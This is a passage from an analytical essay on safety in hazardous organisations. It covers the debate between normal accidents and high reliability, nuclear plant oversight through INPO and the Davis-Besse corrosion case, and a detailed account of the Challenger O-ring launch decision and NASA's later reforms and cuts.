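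Sagan judged that the evidence favoured Perrow. He also found that officers often had reasons to play down accidents, which left their successors with less to learn from. But near misses are ambiguous evidence. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, admire Sagan's collection but point out that a reader could take it as proof of either luck or robust defences. The officer at Volk Field fits either reading. He was not part of any planned safeguard, which suggests luck, but the Berkeley group admired quick improvisation like his. The Thule case is harder to read as proof of robust defences, because the planners had misunderstood their own system.

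### Leveson's objection

Leveson and her colleagues thought both sides had confused reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification over time and under given conditions, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. Either is possible without the other. A chemical plant can turn out its product every day while poisoning its neighbours, and a plant that never starts up is safe but unreliable.

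Accidents can therefore happen when nothing has failed. The *Mars Polar Lander* was lost in 1999 because its landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew was normal. As its specification required, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. Redundancy protects against random failures of single parts, but this error was in how the parts worked together, so more reliable legs or a second copy of the software would have made no difference.

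Some of the Berkeley group's examples were not tightly coupled in the first place, which weakens the group's reply to Perrow. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with limited handovers between them, and they keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it matters. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay its flights or divert them. These operations may owe their safety to slack that engineers and commanders built in, as well as to the attitudes of the people who run them.

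It also limits the value of letting anyone stop the work. A sailor on an aircraft carrier can safely decide alone to wave off a landing, because there is usually little traffic nearby and an aircraft that stays in the air is in no immediate danger. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have had near misses with aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilots could not see the whole pattern of traffic, and only a change in the runways or procedures would remove that danger.

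Leveson and colleagues argue that Perrow should have classified designs rather than whole industries. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the most dangerous part of his chart but have good safety records, whereas mining, which he rated lower, has killed many people. The mining example does not count against Perrow, because he was writing about one kind of accident and most mining deaths are of other kinds. But their more important point, about designs, is right. Engineers can often reduce complexity, add slack or replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, so the risk of a normal accident is partly a choice. Such designs may be less efficient, so a programme under production pressure is less likely to choose them.

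### What would settle the argument

Perrow's theory would be hard to defend if systems that were clearly complex and tightly coupled ran for long enough without a system accident. But someone would have to classify the systems before looking at their accident records. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred the complexity of some systems from how often they had accidents, and he saw no way to avoid this circularity with the cases he had.

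A major accident at an organisation that still had all five habits would be damaging evidence against the Berkeley theory. Its defenders can reply with an argument from Shrivastava and colleagues' attempt at reconciliation, which is that the organisation drifts over time, much as Rasmussen described, until it is unprepared for a sudden demand for close coordination. Williams and Yampolskiy note that a believer in high reliability can then say the organisation had stopped being a high-reliability organisation before the accident. That may be true, but if the only sign of the change is the accident itself, no accident can count against the theory.

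Sagan would have reached a different conclusion if the archives had shown few close calls and prompt, honest learning from each. Leveson's claim that designers can manage the risk of dangerous interactions can be tested more practically. It is wrong if plants that redesign their systems to control those interactions have as many accidents as comparable plants that don't.

A good test of the Berkeley theory would need experts to rate the habits of many similar organisations, year after year, before anyone knew which would have accidents. The American nuclear industry has produced ratings rather like this since the 1980s but keeps them secret.

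### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta before the end of 1979. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, Rickover's first nuclear submarine. But Wilkinson had far less power than Rickover. INPO could not, and still cannot, issue regulations or close a plant.

INPO's main tool is inspection by peers. Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant, about every 17 months at the time of GAO's 1991 report, and judge it against objectives that go beyond the NRC's minimum requirements. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades but shows them to the chief executives of the other nuclear companies. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the chief executives met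 several times a year and had to attend a meeting on the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said that he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear reactors, and knew less about two of its coal-fired units. Companies have a financial incentive as well as the fear of embarrassment, because the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.

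Three Mile Island had shown that the public would not distinguish between a careful utility and a careless one, so an accident at any plant could ruin them all. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this shared risk as the reason competing utilities supported the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The utilities oversee INPO themselves, and have also given it the authority to put pressure on individual members.

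INPO also tackled the failure that had kept the Davis-Besse warning from other operators. Its staff review unusual events at all plants, pick out those that could happen elsewhere, and send reports to every utility. In two cases that GAO describes, INPO issued its warning while NRC staff were still drafting theirs.

Peer pressure alone did not always work. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January INPO's president sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing assessment. It helped to bring down the chief executive, who soon left along with other top executives.

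INPO keeps its findings secret because managers are more open with visitors who won't publish what they hear. But GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public warning because INPO had already sent utilities a private one, which left people who lived near the plants uninformed. The NRC issued about 90 public warnings a year. GAO recommended that it publish a warning even when INPO had already sent one. GAO found no sign that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections in 1991, though in 1982 the NRC had cut one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

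### Whether INPO made the plants safer

Plants ran better after 1979. By the industry's own figures, a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and only one or two by the early 1990s. The average reactor produced less than 60% of its maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. Workers' radiation doses also fell.

It is much harder to say how much of this INPO caused, because every nuclear utility joined, leaving no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also imposed many changes after the accident, including better control rooms and training, and placed resident inspectors at the plants. Dozens of reactors that started up in the 1970s and 1980s got past their early faults, and several poor performers closed. Utilities also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns, with or without INPO's evaluations.

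Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety applies here too, because the number of automatic shutdowns measures reliability directly and safety only indirectly. An automatic shutdown means that a safety system has worked as intended. Fewer shutdowns are good if fewer things are going wrong, but a manager can also reduce the count by making the system slower to trip.

Meltdowns would be a better measure of the reforms than smaller events, but there have been too few to show a trend. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when the accident happened, and have run for about 4,500 since without another meltdown. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, a single accident would still have a 10% chance of falling in the first tenth of the record. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the absence of a second meltdown does not prove that the reforms worked.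 The case for them rests on the sharp fall in smaller events across the industry and on the plausibility of the methods.

### Profit-seeking owners

A later change in the industry came closer to an experiment. From the late 1990s many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money.

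In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) used difference-in-differences to compare the change in safety at the plants that were sold with the change over the same period at those that were not. For example, if unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at sold plants and from 1.0 to 0.8 at the rest, the estimated effect of the sales would be a reduction of 0.2, and the other 0.2 would count as part of a general trend. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires and radiation doses. She found that safety improved after the sales and that the plants also generated more electricity. In *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, a summary for general readers, she wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

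Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents. A regulated utility could often recover the cost of a long shutdown from its customers, but an independent owner earns nothing while the plant is closed. This is strong evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always makes hazardous work less safe. The effect depends on what the owner is paid for and how much a mistake costs.

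The improvement may owe as much to the buyers' experience as to the profit motive, since many of them already ran several reactors. INPO and the NRC also kept inspecting every plant, whoever owned it, and nobody knows what would have happened without them. The study provides little evidence about catastrophes, because fifty reactors running for ten years provide only 500 reactor-years. Even if the sales had raised the annual risk of a meltdown at each reactor from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, there would have been a 61% chance of seeing none. Hausman warned that the fleet was ageing and that some plants might struggle to stay profitable in the longer run, which could weaken the incentive she described.

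### Davis-Besse again

The most serious known lapse of this period occurred at Davis-Besse, the plant whose near miss in 1977 had gone unheeded. In March 2002 workers repairing a nozzle on top of the reactor found a cavity about the size of a football in the vessel's steel lid. Water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, meant to resist corrosion, still held back the pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

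Rust-coloured deposits had been building up on the lid for years, and fine particles of rust had repeatedly clogged filters in the containment building. Staff had come to treat the deposits as routine and had put off a modification that would have let them inspect and clean the lid properly. This was normalisation of deviance at a plant that INPO had been evaluating for two decades. The NRC's published indicators for the plant had been good because they counted events such as shutdowns, and a slowly corroding lid doesn't cause any until it fails.

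Davis-Besse shows how the incentive Hausman describes can fail, although it does not directly contradict her, because FirstEnergy had not acquired the plant in the kind of sale she studied. A shutdown for inspection costs money at once, whereas a corroded lid costs nothing until someone finds it or it breaks. In the autumn of 2001, after inspectors had found cracked nozzles at similar plants, NRC staff drafted an order that would have closed Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked to wait for its planned refuelling at the end of March, and the two sides settled on 16 February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced the agency's decision. He also found that the NRC had in practice come to demand absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant, although under its own rules a lack of reasonable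 assurance of safety was enough. The repairs and closure lasted two years and cost FirstEnergy about $600 million.

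## The Space Shuttle and the loss of Challenger, 1972 to 1988

The NRC's demand for proof of danger at Davis-Besse had a precedent at NASA. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers who wanted to postpone the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* were expected to prove it would fail. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next day, and its crew of seven died. By then NASA had been working for 14 years under a mandate that made sense only if the shuttle flew often.

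### A mandate for frequent flights

President Nixon approved the shuttle in January 1972. NASA had promised Congress a reusable vehicle that would make trips to orbit routine and cheap. Such a vehicle is expensive to develop and maintain, so each flight is cheap only if there are many. One early plan had a launch every week. But the White House held the development budget to about $5 billion, roughly half the cost of the fully reusable design NASA preferred, so NASA settled for an orbiter with a throwaway fuel tank and two solid-fuel boosters.

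Cost also decided who built the boosters. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), NASA's selection board ranked the Utah company Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification. It chose Thiokol in 1973 because the company's bid was the cheapest, and judged that the technical weaknesses would be easy to correct.

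In July 1982, after four test flights, President Reagan made the shuttle the country's main launcher and told NASA to make it "fully operational". NASA flew nine missions in 1985, when it was planning to reach 24 a year by 1990. It scheduled 15 for 1986, but the Rogers Commission thought it would probably not have managed that many.

Spare parts ran short because NASA had put off buying them for years to pay for more urgent things. In October 1985 it cut $83 million from the $285 million that managers said they needed for orbiter supplies. It had 32,000 items in stock when it should have had 50,000. Technicians took parts from one orbiter to get another ready, which doubled the work and the chances of damaging something. *Challenger* needed about 300 parts before its last flight, and technicians borrowed 45 of them from other orbiters.

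The programme was short of people as well as parts. The two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year, and the astronaut Henry Hartsfield expected that someone would have to delay a launch in 1986 because the crew wasn't ready. Harold Draughon, who managed the integration of missions, spent more than half his time on minor cargo that customers had added late, and complained that he was working on chicken eggs when he should have been working on rocket stages. Some contract staff at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch on 6 January 1986.

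Flights also came too close together for anyone to learn from the previous one. NASA held the readiness review for *Challenger* while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors finished examining that shuttle's boosters and found damaged seals.

As the work grew, NASA reduced its safety staff, apparently because it thought an operational vehicle needed less oversight. The Rogers Commission found that the chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20, one of whom spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another a tenth. At Kennedy and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, safety offices reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

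These shortages left little time to study an anomaly and made any pause for a redesign very expensive, at a time when engineers were finding more and more damage in the boosters. They did not themselves cause the seal failure that destroyed *Challenger*.

### The joint

Workers at Kennedy assembled each booster from four steel segments. The joints between segments, called field joints, each had two thin rubber O-rings to keep in the burning gas. A layer of putty protected the rings from heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the first ring, called the primary, into the gap between the metal parts. If the primary failed to seal, the secondary ring was the backup.

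In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. Its engineers had expected the pressure to close the joint more tightly, but the joint's two sides bent apart instead. Thiokol thought this would cause no great trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He later drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned that a leak of hot gas would be catastrophic. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo.

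NASA first classified the joint as Criticality 1R, which meant that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In 1982 Marshall concluded from new tests that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. The joint then broke a NASA rule that no single failure of this kind should destroy the vehicle, so headquarters waived the rule a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work unless a joint's dimensions were unusually bad, and NASA's problem reports still listed the joint as 1R five weeks after the accident.

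### How NASA came to accept the damage

Thiokol and NASA had designed the joint so that hot gas would never touch the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and nobody mentioned it at the next readiness review. Vaughan found that NASA repeatedly went through the same five steps after that: a signal of danger, an official act acknowledging it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch.

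After flight 41-B, in February 1984, inspectors found burned primary O-rings in a field joint and in the joint that attached a nozzle to its booster. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record to track it. Engineers then calculated that a jet of gas through a hole in the putty could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory joint had held its pressure with 0.095 inches missing. Relying on that margin of about 5%, NASA headquarters accepted "the possibility of some O-ring erosion" on 30 March, and the next shuttle flew a week later.

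| Flight | What inspectors found | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 inches burned from a primary ring in a field joint | No mention at the next readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Burned primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Accepted erosion up to a predicted maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot past the primary rings in two field joints, and heat damage to a secondary ring | Accepted the risk because exposure was brief and there was a second ring |
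| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 inches burned from a primary ring in a nozzle joint, which had never sealed, and 0.032 inches from the secondary | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The accepted damage grew from none to a little erosion, and then to gas getting past the first ring. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People stop seeing a departure from the original design standard as deviant because they compare each new case with those they have already accepted. NASA usually described such damage as within the "experience base", which grew each time a shuttle flew with worse damage and survived.

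In Rasmussen's model, workers drift towards danger through small shortcuts that nobody records. NASA instead accepted O-ring erosion through formal reviews, with calculations and signatures. Another review would not necessarily have stopped this, since each one set a precedent for the next.

Thiokol had predicted that a nozzle joint would lose at most 0.070 inches from its primary O-ring, but the loss on flight 51-B was more than twice that. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, it was also suspect for the field joint. Mulloy replied that Marshall had traced the fault to a leak test, which had used too little pressure, so the putty could hide an O-ring that didn't seal. Marshall therefore raised the test pressure for nozzle joints to 200 pounds per square inch, which it already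 used for field joints.

But the leak test, which was meant to protect the seal, was also one of the most likely causes of damage to it. Higher test pressure blew more holes in the putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the rings. Marshall and Thiokol both knew this. As the pressure in the nozzle tests rose from 50 to 100 and then to 200 pounds, the share of flights with nozzle damage rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. In the field joints, inspectors found damage on only one of the first nine flights, whose boosters were nearly all tested at lower pressures, and on six of the next 15. That second count comes from a table in the Commission's report, although the report's text puts the share at over half.

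Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the reasoning to that of a Russian roulette player who survives one shot and concludes that the next is less dangerous.

### The engineers' alarm in 1985

The worst field-joint damage of early 1985 followed the coldest launch so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F. Thiokol engineers then ran bench tests to see how quickly the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. In a real booster the joint opened within about 0.6 seconds of ignition.

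In the Online Ethics Center's *Early Evidence of a Temperature Effect*, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly recalls that the nozzle damage on flight 51-B made him fear the same failure in a field joint, especially in the cold. On 31 July 1985 he warned his vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, that the company could lose a shuttle and everyone aboard unless it set up a team to fix the joint. Thiokol set up the team in August but gave it little help. Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report of 1 October with "HELP!" and wrote that others were delaying the team by every possible means.

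In December Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem in its tracking system while the team was still looking for a solution. Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, later told William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, that he did so "because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff recorded the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, so nobody raised it as an open constraint on *Challenger*'s launch. Mulloy later called the closure an error.

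### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon of 27 January, Ebeling learned that the temperature at Kennedy would fall to around 20°F overnight. He called a meeting of engineers, who were alarmed because this was far colder than anything they had experience with. By 8:45 p.m. Eastern time, Thiokol's staff in Utah were on a conference call with managers at Marshall and Kennedy. The Rogers Commission later reconstructed the discussion from the participants' testimony.

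Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would be slower to seal, and compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring took too long, the joint might open before the secondary could take over. When someone asked him to quantify the danger, he said he couldn't, although he knew the cold made things worse. Someone else pointed out that soot had also passed a ring in October, on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the soot on the 53°F flight had been blacker, and that there had been much more of it.

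Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation, which was not to launch if the rings were colder than 53°F. George Hardy, the deputy director of science and engineering at Marshall, said he was appalled, but also that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He objected that they were creating a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that under such a rule NASA might have to wait until April. (A run of 24 successes cannot exclude a failure rate of about 12%.)

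Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the senior vice-president, said the managers would have to decide, and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching.

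When the call resumed at about 11 pm, Thiokol recommended launching. It argued that the data on temperature were inconclusive, that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the previous worst case and still seal, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not. The managers based the second claim on tests in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, but a nozzle ring had lost 0.171 inches the previous April. Officially, NASA had not been able to count on the secondary ring since 1982.

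Thiokol had a veto when the call began, because Hardy would not have overruled it. Lund tried to explain to the Commission why his company gave it up. He said that Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly that he could not have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the six field joints held even on the day of the accident. The engineers had good reason for doubt but no proof, and under the usual rule doubt would have been enough to stop the launch.

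Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at Kennedy, kept arguing for a delay while his colleagues in Utah conferred. He told the NASA managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions the motor was qualified for.

### The data that nobody plotted

During the discussion, managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage. Seven flights had damage in a field joint, with the rings at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures show no clear pattern because they leave out every flight whose rings came back intact. When the Rogers Commission added those flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of 20 at 66°F or above. One of those 20 should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could examine them.

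If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 23 that inspectors could examine. The chance that they would include the four coldest would then be 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or 1 in 253. Two other comparisons from the same flight records test how robust the pattern is.

| Flights and joints compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | Chance of such cold results if temperature made no difference |
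|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints, all examined flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 19 | 1 in 253 |
| Field joints, flights since the higher-pressure leak test became standard | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | 1 in 91 |
| Field and nozzle joints together | 4 of 4 | 10 of 19 | 1 in 9 |

The second row matters because all four cold flights came after the leak-test pressure was raised, so the test could have caused their damage. But the test cannot explain the whole pattern, because warm flights with the same test usually escaped damage in the field joints. The third row may help explain why the pattern was easy to miss. Nozzle joints were damaged so often in warm weather that anyone who looked at all the O-rings together would have seen only a weak effect of cold. The probabilities in the table are also somewhat too low, because the Commission chose its dividing line after seeing the results.

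Mulloy had evidence for his position. Motors fired on the ground at 40, 45 and 49°F had shown no damage, and in two bench tests an O-ring had worked at 30°F. But before the ground firings, technicians had smoothed the putty by hand, removing holes that a real booster would have had, and the bench tests did not use an actual joint.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley used the records of the 23 flights to estimate the risk at 31°F, the temperature of *Challenger*'s joints. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13% or more, and at about 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F. The estimate is rough, because it extends the trend 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. If the true figure was near 13%, *Challenger* was likely to survive the launch. NASA would then have had a successful flight at 31°F in its experience base, and the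 engineers would have found it harder to argue for a limit of 53°F the next time.

Thiokol's engineers had not done this analysis either. They chose 53°F because it was the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown, although that flight had suffered some of the worst damage. With a graph of all the flights, they could have argued for a temperature limit in the sixties and given Marshall the numbers it asked for.

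### What reached the top

Before every launch, NASA held a series of flight readiness reviews. Thiokol certified the boosters to Mulloy's office at Marshall, which NASA called Level III. Marshall reported to Level II, under Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager at the Johnson Space Center in Texas. Level I, under Jesse Moore, held the final review at headquarters. The Rogers Commission counted as many as five briefings on the boosters at Marshall before the one at headquarters.

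Each briefing was shorter than the last. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol prepared an 18-page analysis warning that low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the O-rings. Two weeks later, the briefing at headquarters was a single page that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. A senior official who has to approve an entire shuttle can't study 18 pages on every part, so somebody has to summarise. But the people who summarise have already decided that the problem is acceptable, and they leave out details that might have led someone else to disagree.

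Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, and it leaves the people at the top dependent on judgements they cannot check. NASA's reporting rules had the same effect. In 1983, to streamline the system for routine flights, NASA stopped requiring Level III to report every flight safety problem to Level II. Marshall also stopped treating O-ring erosion as an anomaly in its reports to Level II, so the erosion no longer triggered the procedure for anomalies. On 19 August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a detailed history of the erosion, but the briefing bypassed Aldrich.

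But some of the silence was deliberate. On the afternoon before the launch, Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, suggested that his superiors alert Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to. At about 11:30 that night, shortly after the argument with Thiokol, Reinartz and Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to discuss rough seas in the area where ships were waiting to recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy told the Commission that Level III was responsible for the question and had settled it, and that no launch rule had been broken. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, learned of Thiokol's concern the evening before the launch and of its change of mind at five the next morning, but did not tell Aldrich or Moore.

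Aldrich, Moore, the director of Kennedy and the launch director, Gene Thomas, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known of them. The Rogers Commission attributed the failure partly to a tendency among Marshall's managers to contain serious problems and try to solve them internally. This was more than structural secrecy, because Reinartz knew what he was keeping from Aldrich, even if he thought it unimportant.

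### Rule-following or a knowing gamble

Vaughan at first expected to write about misconduct. She told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the Commission's report had suggested "amoral, calculating managers" who ignored the rules to keep to a schedule. After reading the original documents in the National Archives, she concluded that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and had consistently followed it. She also thought the Commission had misunderstood how NASA's managers used words. Rogers, for example, took a launch constraint to be something that stopped a launch, but Mulloy explained that it obliged him to review the latest damage before each flight and show that it was within NASA's experience.

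In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan explained the accident as a mistake that the organisation had produced. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* lists the features of NASA's culture that she thought responsible: a demand for businesslike efficiency, production pressure, deference to hierarchy and obedience to rules. If she is right, replacing the managers would not have helped much, because their successors would have worked under the same pressures and learned to accept the same damage.

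The Commission was harsher. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, says the Commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous, and had failed to prevent a predictable accident. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer. Mason denied that Marshall's criticism had made much difference to him. Boisjoly felt that the managers were under great pressure, though he accepted their right to overrule him.

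The documents contain little evidence that managers expected a disaster and launched anyway. After the cold flight in January 1985, Mulloy ordered a summary of every case of erosion. In August, Thiokol advised NASA that it was safe to continue flying. Boisjoly testified that until the cold forecast he had been comfortable enough with flights in normal conditions, because tests had shown that the rings kept contact in the first moments after ignition. A manager who thought the loss of a shuttle likely would also have been foolish to launch for the sake of the schedule, since an accident would delay the programme far longer than waiting a few days for warmer weather.

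But the managers knew they were taking some risk, and their own reviews used the words "accept risk". Vaughan's claim that they followed the rules is also too generous to Marshall in 1985. NASA required Marshall to tell Level II about a launch constraint, but Marshall did not. A Marshall letter of 1980 allowed managers to lift a constraint only when they had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy applied a looser standard, which required only that any damage stay within past experience, and nozzle joints eroded again on four of the six flights for which he waived the constraint.

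The normalisation of deviance is the best explanation of how capable people came to fly with damage that their own design did not allow. It is a weaker explanation of the last six months, when the bench tests, Boisjoly's memo and the failed nozzle seal gave them specific reasons to stop. The Rogers Commission found that the August briefing alone had given headquarters enough information to require a repair before the next flight. It found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch, but the flight schedule already gave NASA a strong reason to avoid any delay.

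### The reforms of 1986 to 1988

NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months. Thiokol redesigned the field joint, adding a third O-ring, heaters to keep the rubber warm, and a metal lip that limited how far the joint could open. Interlocking insulation replaced the putty. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, oversaw the work. In August 1988 engineers fired a full-size motor after deliberately making flaws in its seals, and it held.

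NASA also changed its organisation. The Rogers Commission had called for a strong central safety authority and a working panel on shuttle flight safety. In July 1986 NASA created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the administrator. It also moved control of the shuttle programme from Johnson to headquarters, so that Marshall's managers answered to a director there, and gave astronauts a larger role in management and launch decisions.

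President Reagan relieved some of the production pressure in August 1986 by taking most commercial satellites off the shuttle. The Rogers Commission recorded that NASA's planning staff had advised the agency to reconsider how quickly it increased the flight rate. NASA also cancelled the Centaur, a rocket stage full of volatile liquid fuel it had planned to carry in the cargo bay on two flights in May 1986. Missing those dates would have delayed two space probes by a year. Before the accident, NASA had granted several safety waivers for the Centaur and left safety improvements out of the first two stages to save time.

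On 29 September 1988, *Discovery* made the first shuttle flight since the accident. By then engineers had direct evidence that the new joint could tolerate a flawed seal. Nobody could test the new safety office in the same way until managers under schedule pressure wanted to launch against its advice.

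## NASA's cuts, reforms and relapses, 1990 to 2026

The safety office that NASA created after *Challenger* never had the direct authority over safety throughout the agency that the Rogers Commission had asked for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), each human spaceflight centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director and got most of its money from the programmes it checked. A safety manager who wanted more engineers to study an anomaly might have to ask the people whose launch the study could delay. The General Accounting Office criticised this arrangement in 1990 and called for central funding, which NASA still had not introduced when it lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

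NASA is a good case for studying whether reforms last, because investigators examined it after the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and again after the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule went wrong in 2024.

### Fewer people for the same shuttle

NASA lost its strongest political argument when the Cold War ended, but it kept its ambitions. Between 1993 and 2002 its budget lost 13% of its purchasing power. The shuttle's budget lost about 40% over roughly the same period, because NASA was also building the International Space Station. From 1994 the White House budget office made NASA pay for the station's cost overruns out of its human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme.

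Much of the shuttle's cost was wages. The programme's workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002, and the number of NASA employees among them fell from 3,781 to 1,718. The cuts had started in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, partly in the belief that NASA had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and added too many layers of inspection.

Daniel Goldin, who ran NASA from 1992 to 2001, believed that the people who did the work should be responsible for its quality, and that checks and balances could get in their way. When staff told him that cuts would affect the shuttle's safety, he called the warning "a bunch of crap". In 1995 a committee under Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early crewed flights, described the shuttle as "a mature and reliable system" and advised NASA to hand its operation to a single company, with much less oversight. By then the shuttle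 had flown just over 40 times since *Challenger* without an accident, a record still consistent with a failure rate of about 7%.

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. The panel thought that calling the shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Clinton that NASA was about to abolish its best protection, the system in which a government team and a contractor's team checked each other's work.

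In October 1996, NASA merged shuttle contracts into a single contract with United Space Alliance, a joint venture of its two largest shuttle contractors. The company had to meet safety conditions before it could earn any performance fee, and it kept 35% of any savings. NASA replaced much of its "oversight" with what it called "insight", meaning it followed the contractor's work through reviews and statistics. It dropped tens of thousands of government inspections, and many experienced engineers changed jobs. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no evidence that merging the contracts had by itself made the shuttle more dangerous, but concluded that NASA had lost technical expertise and become more dependent on the company to find problems.

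Goldin also reversed one of the main reforms of 1986 by moving control of the shuttle from headquarters back to the Johnson Space Center. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, objected that this would restore the flawed structure NASA had before *Challenger*. Goldin went ahead in February 1996, about ten years after the reform, and O'Connor resigned.

Managers had clear warnings of the cuts' effects. After two close calls on one flight in July 1999, a NASA team led by Harry McDonald criticised "success-engendered safety optimism" and asked NASA to restore its safety staff as independent overseers. In early 2000 NASA stopped cutting and began to hire. But two years later, in its budget request for 2003, it cut its five-year plan for shuttle upgrades from $1.836 billion to $1.220 billion, mainly to cover rising operating costs.

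### Faster, better, cheaper

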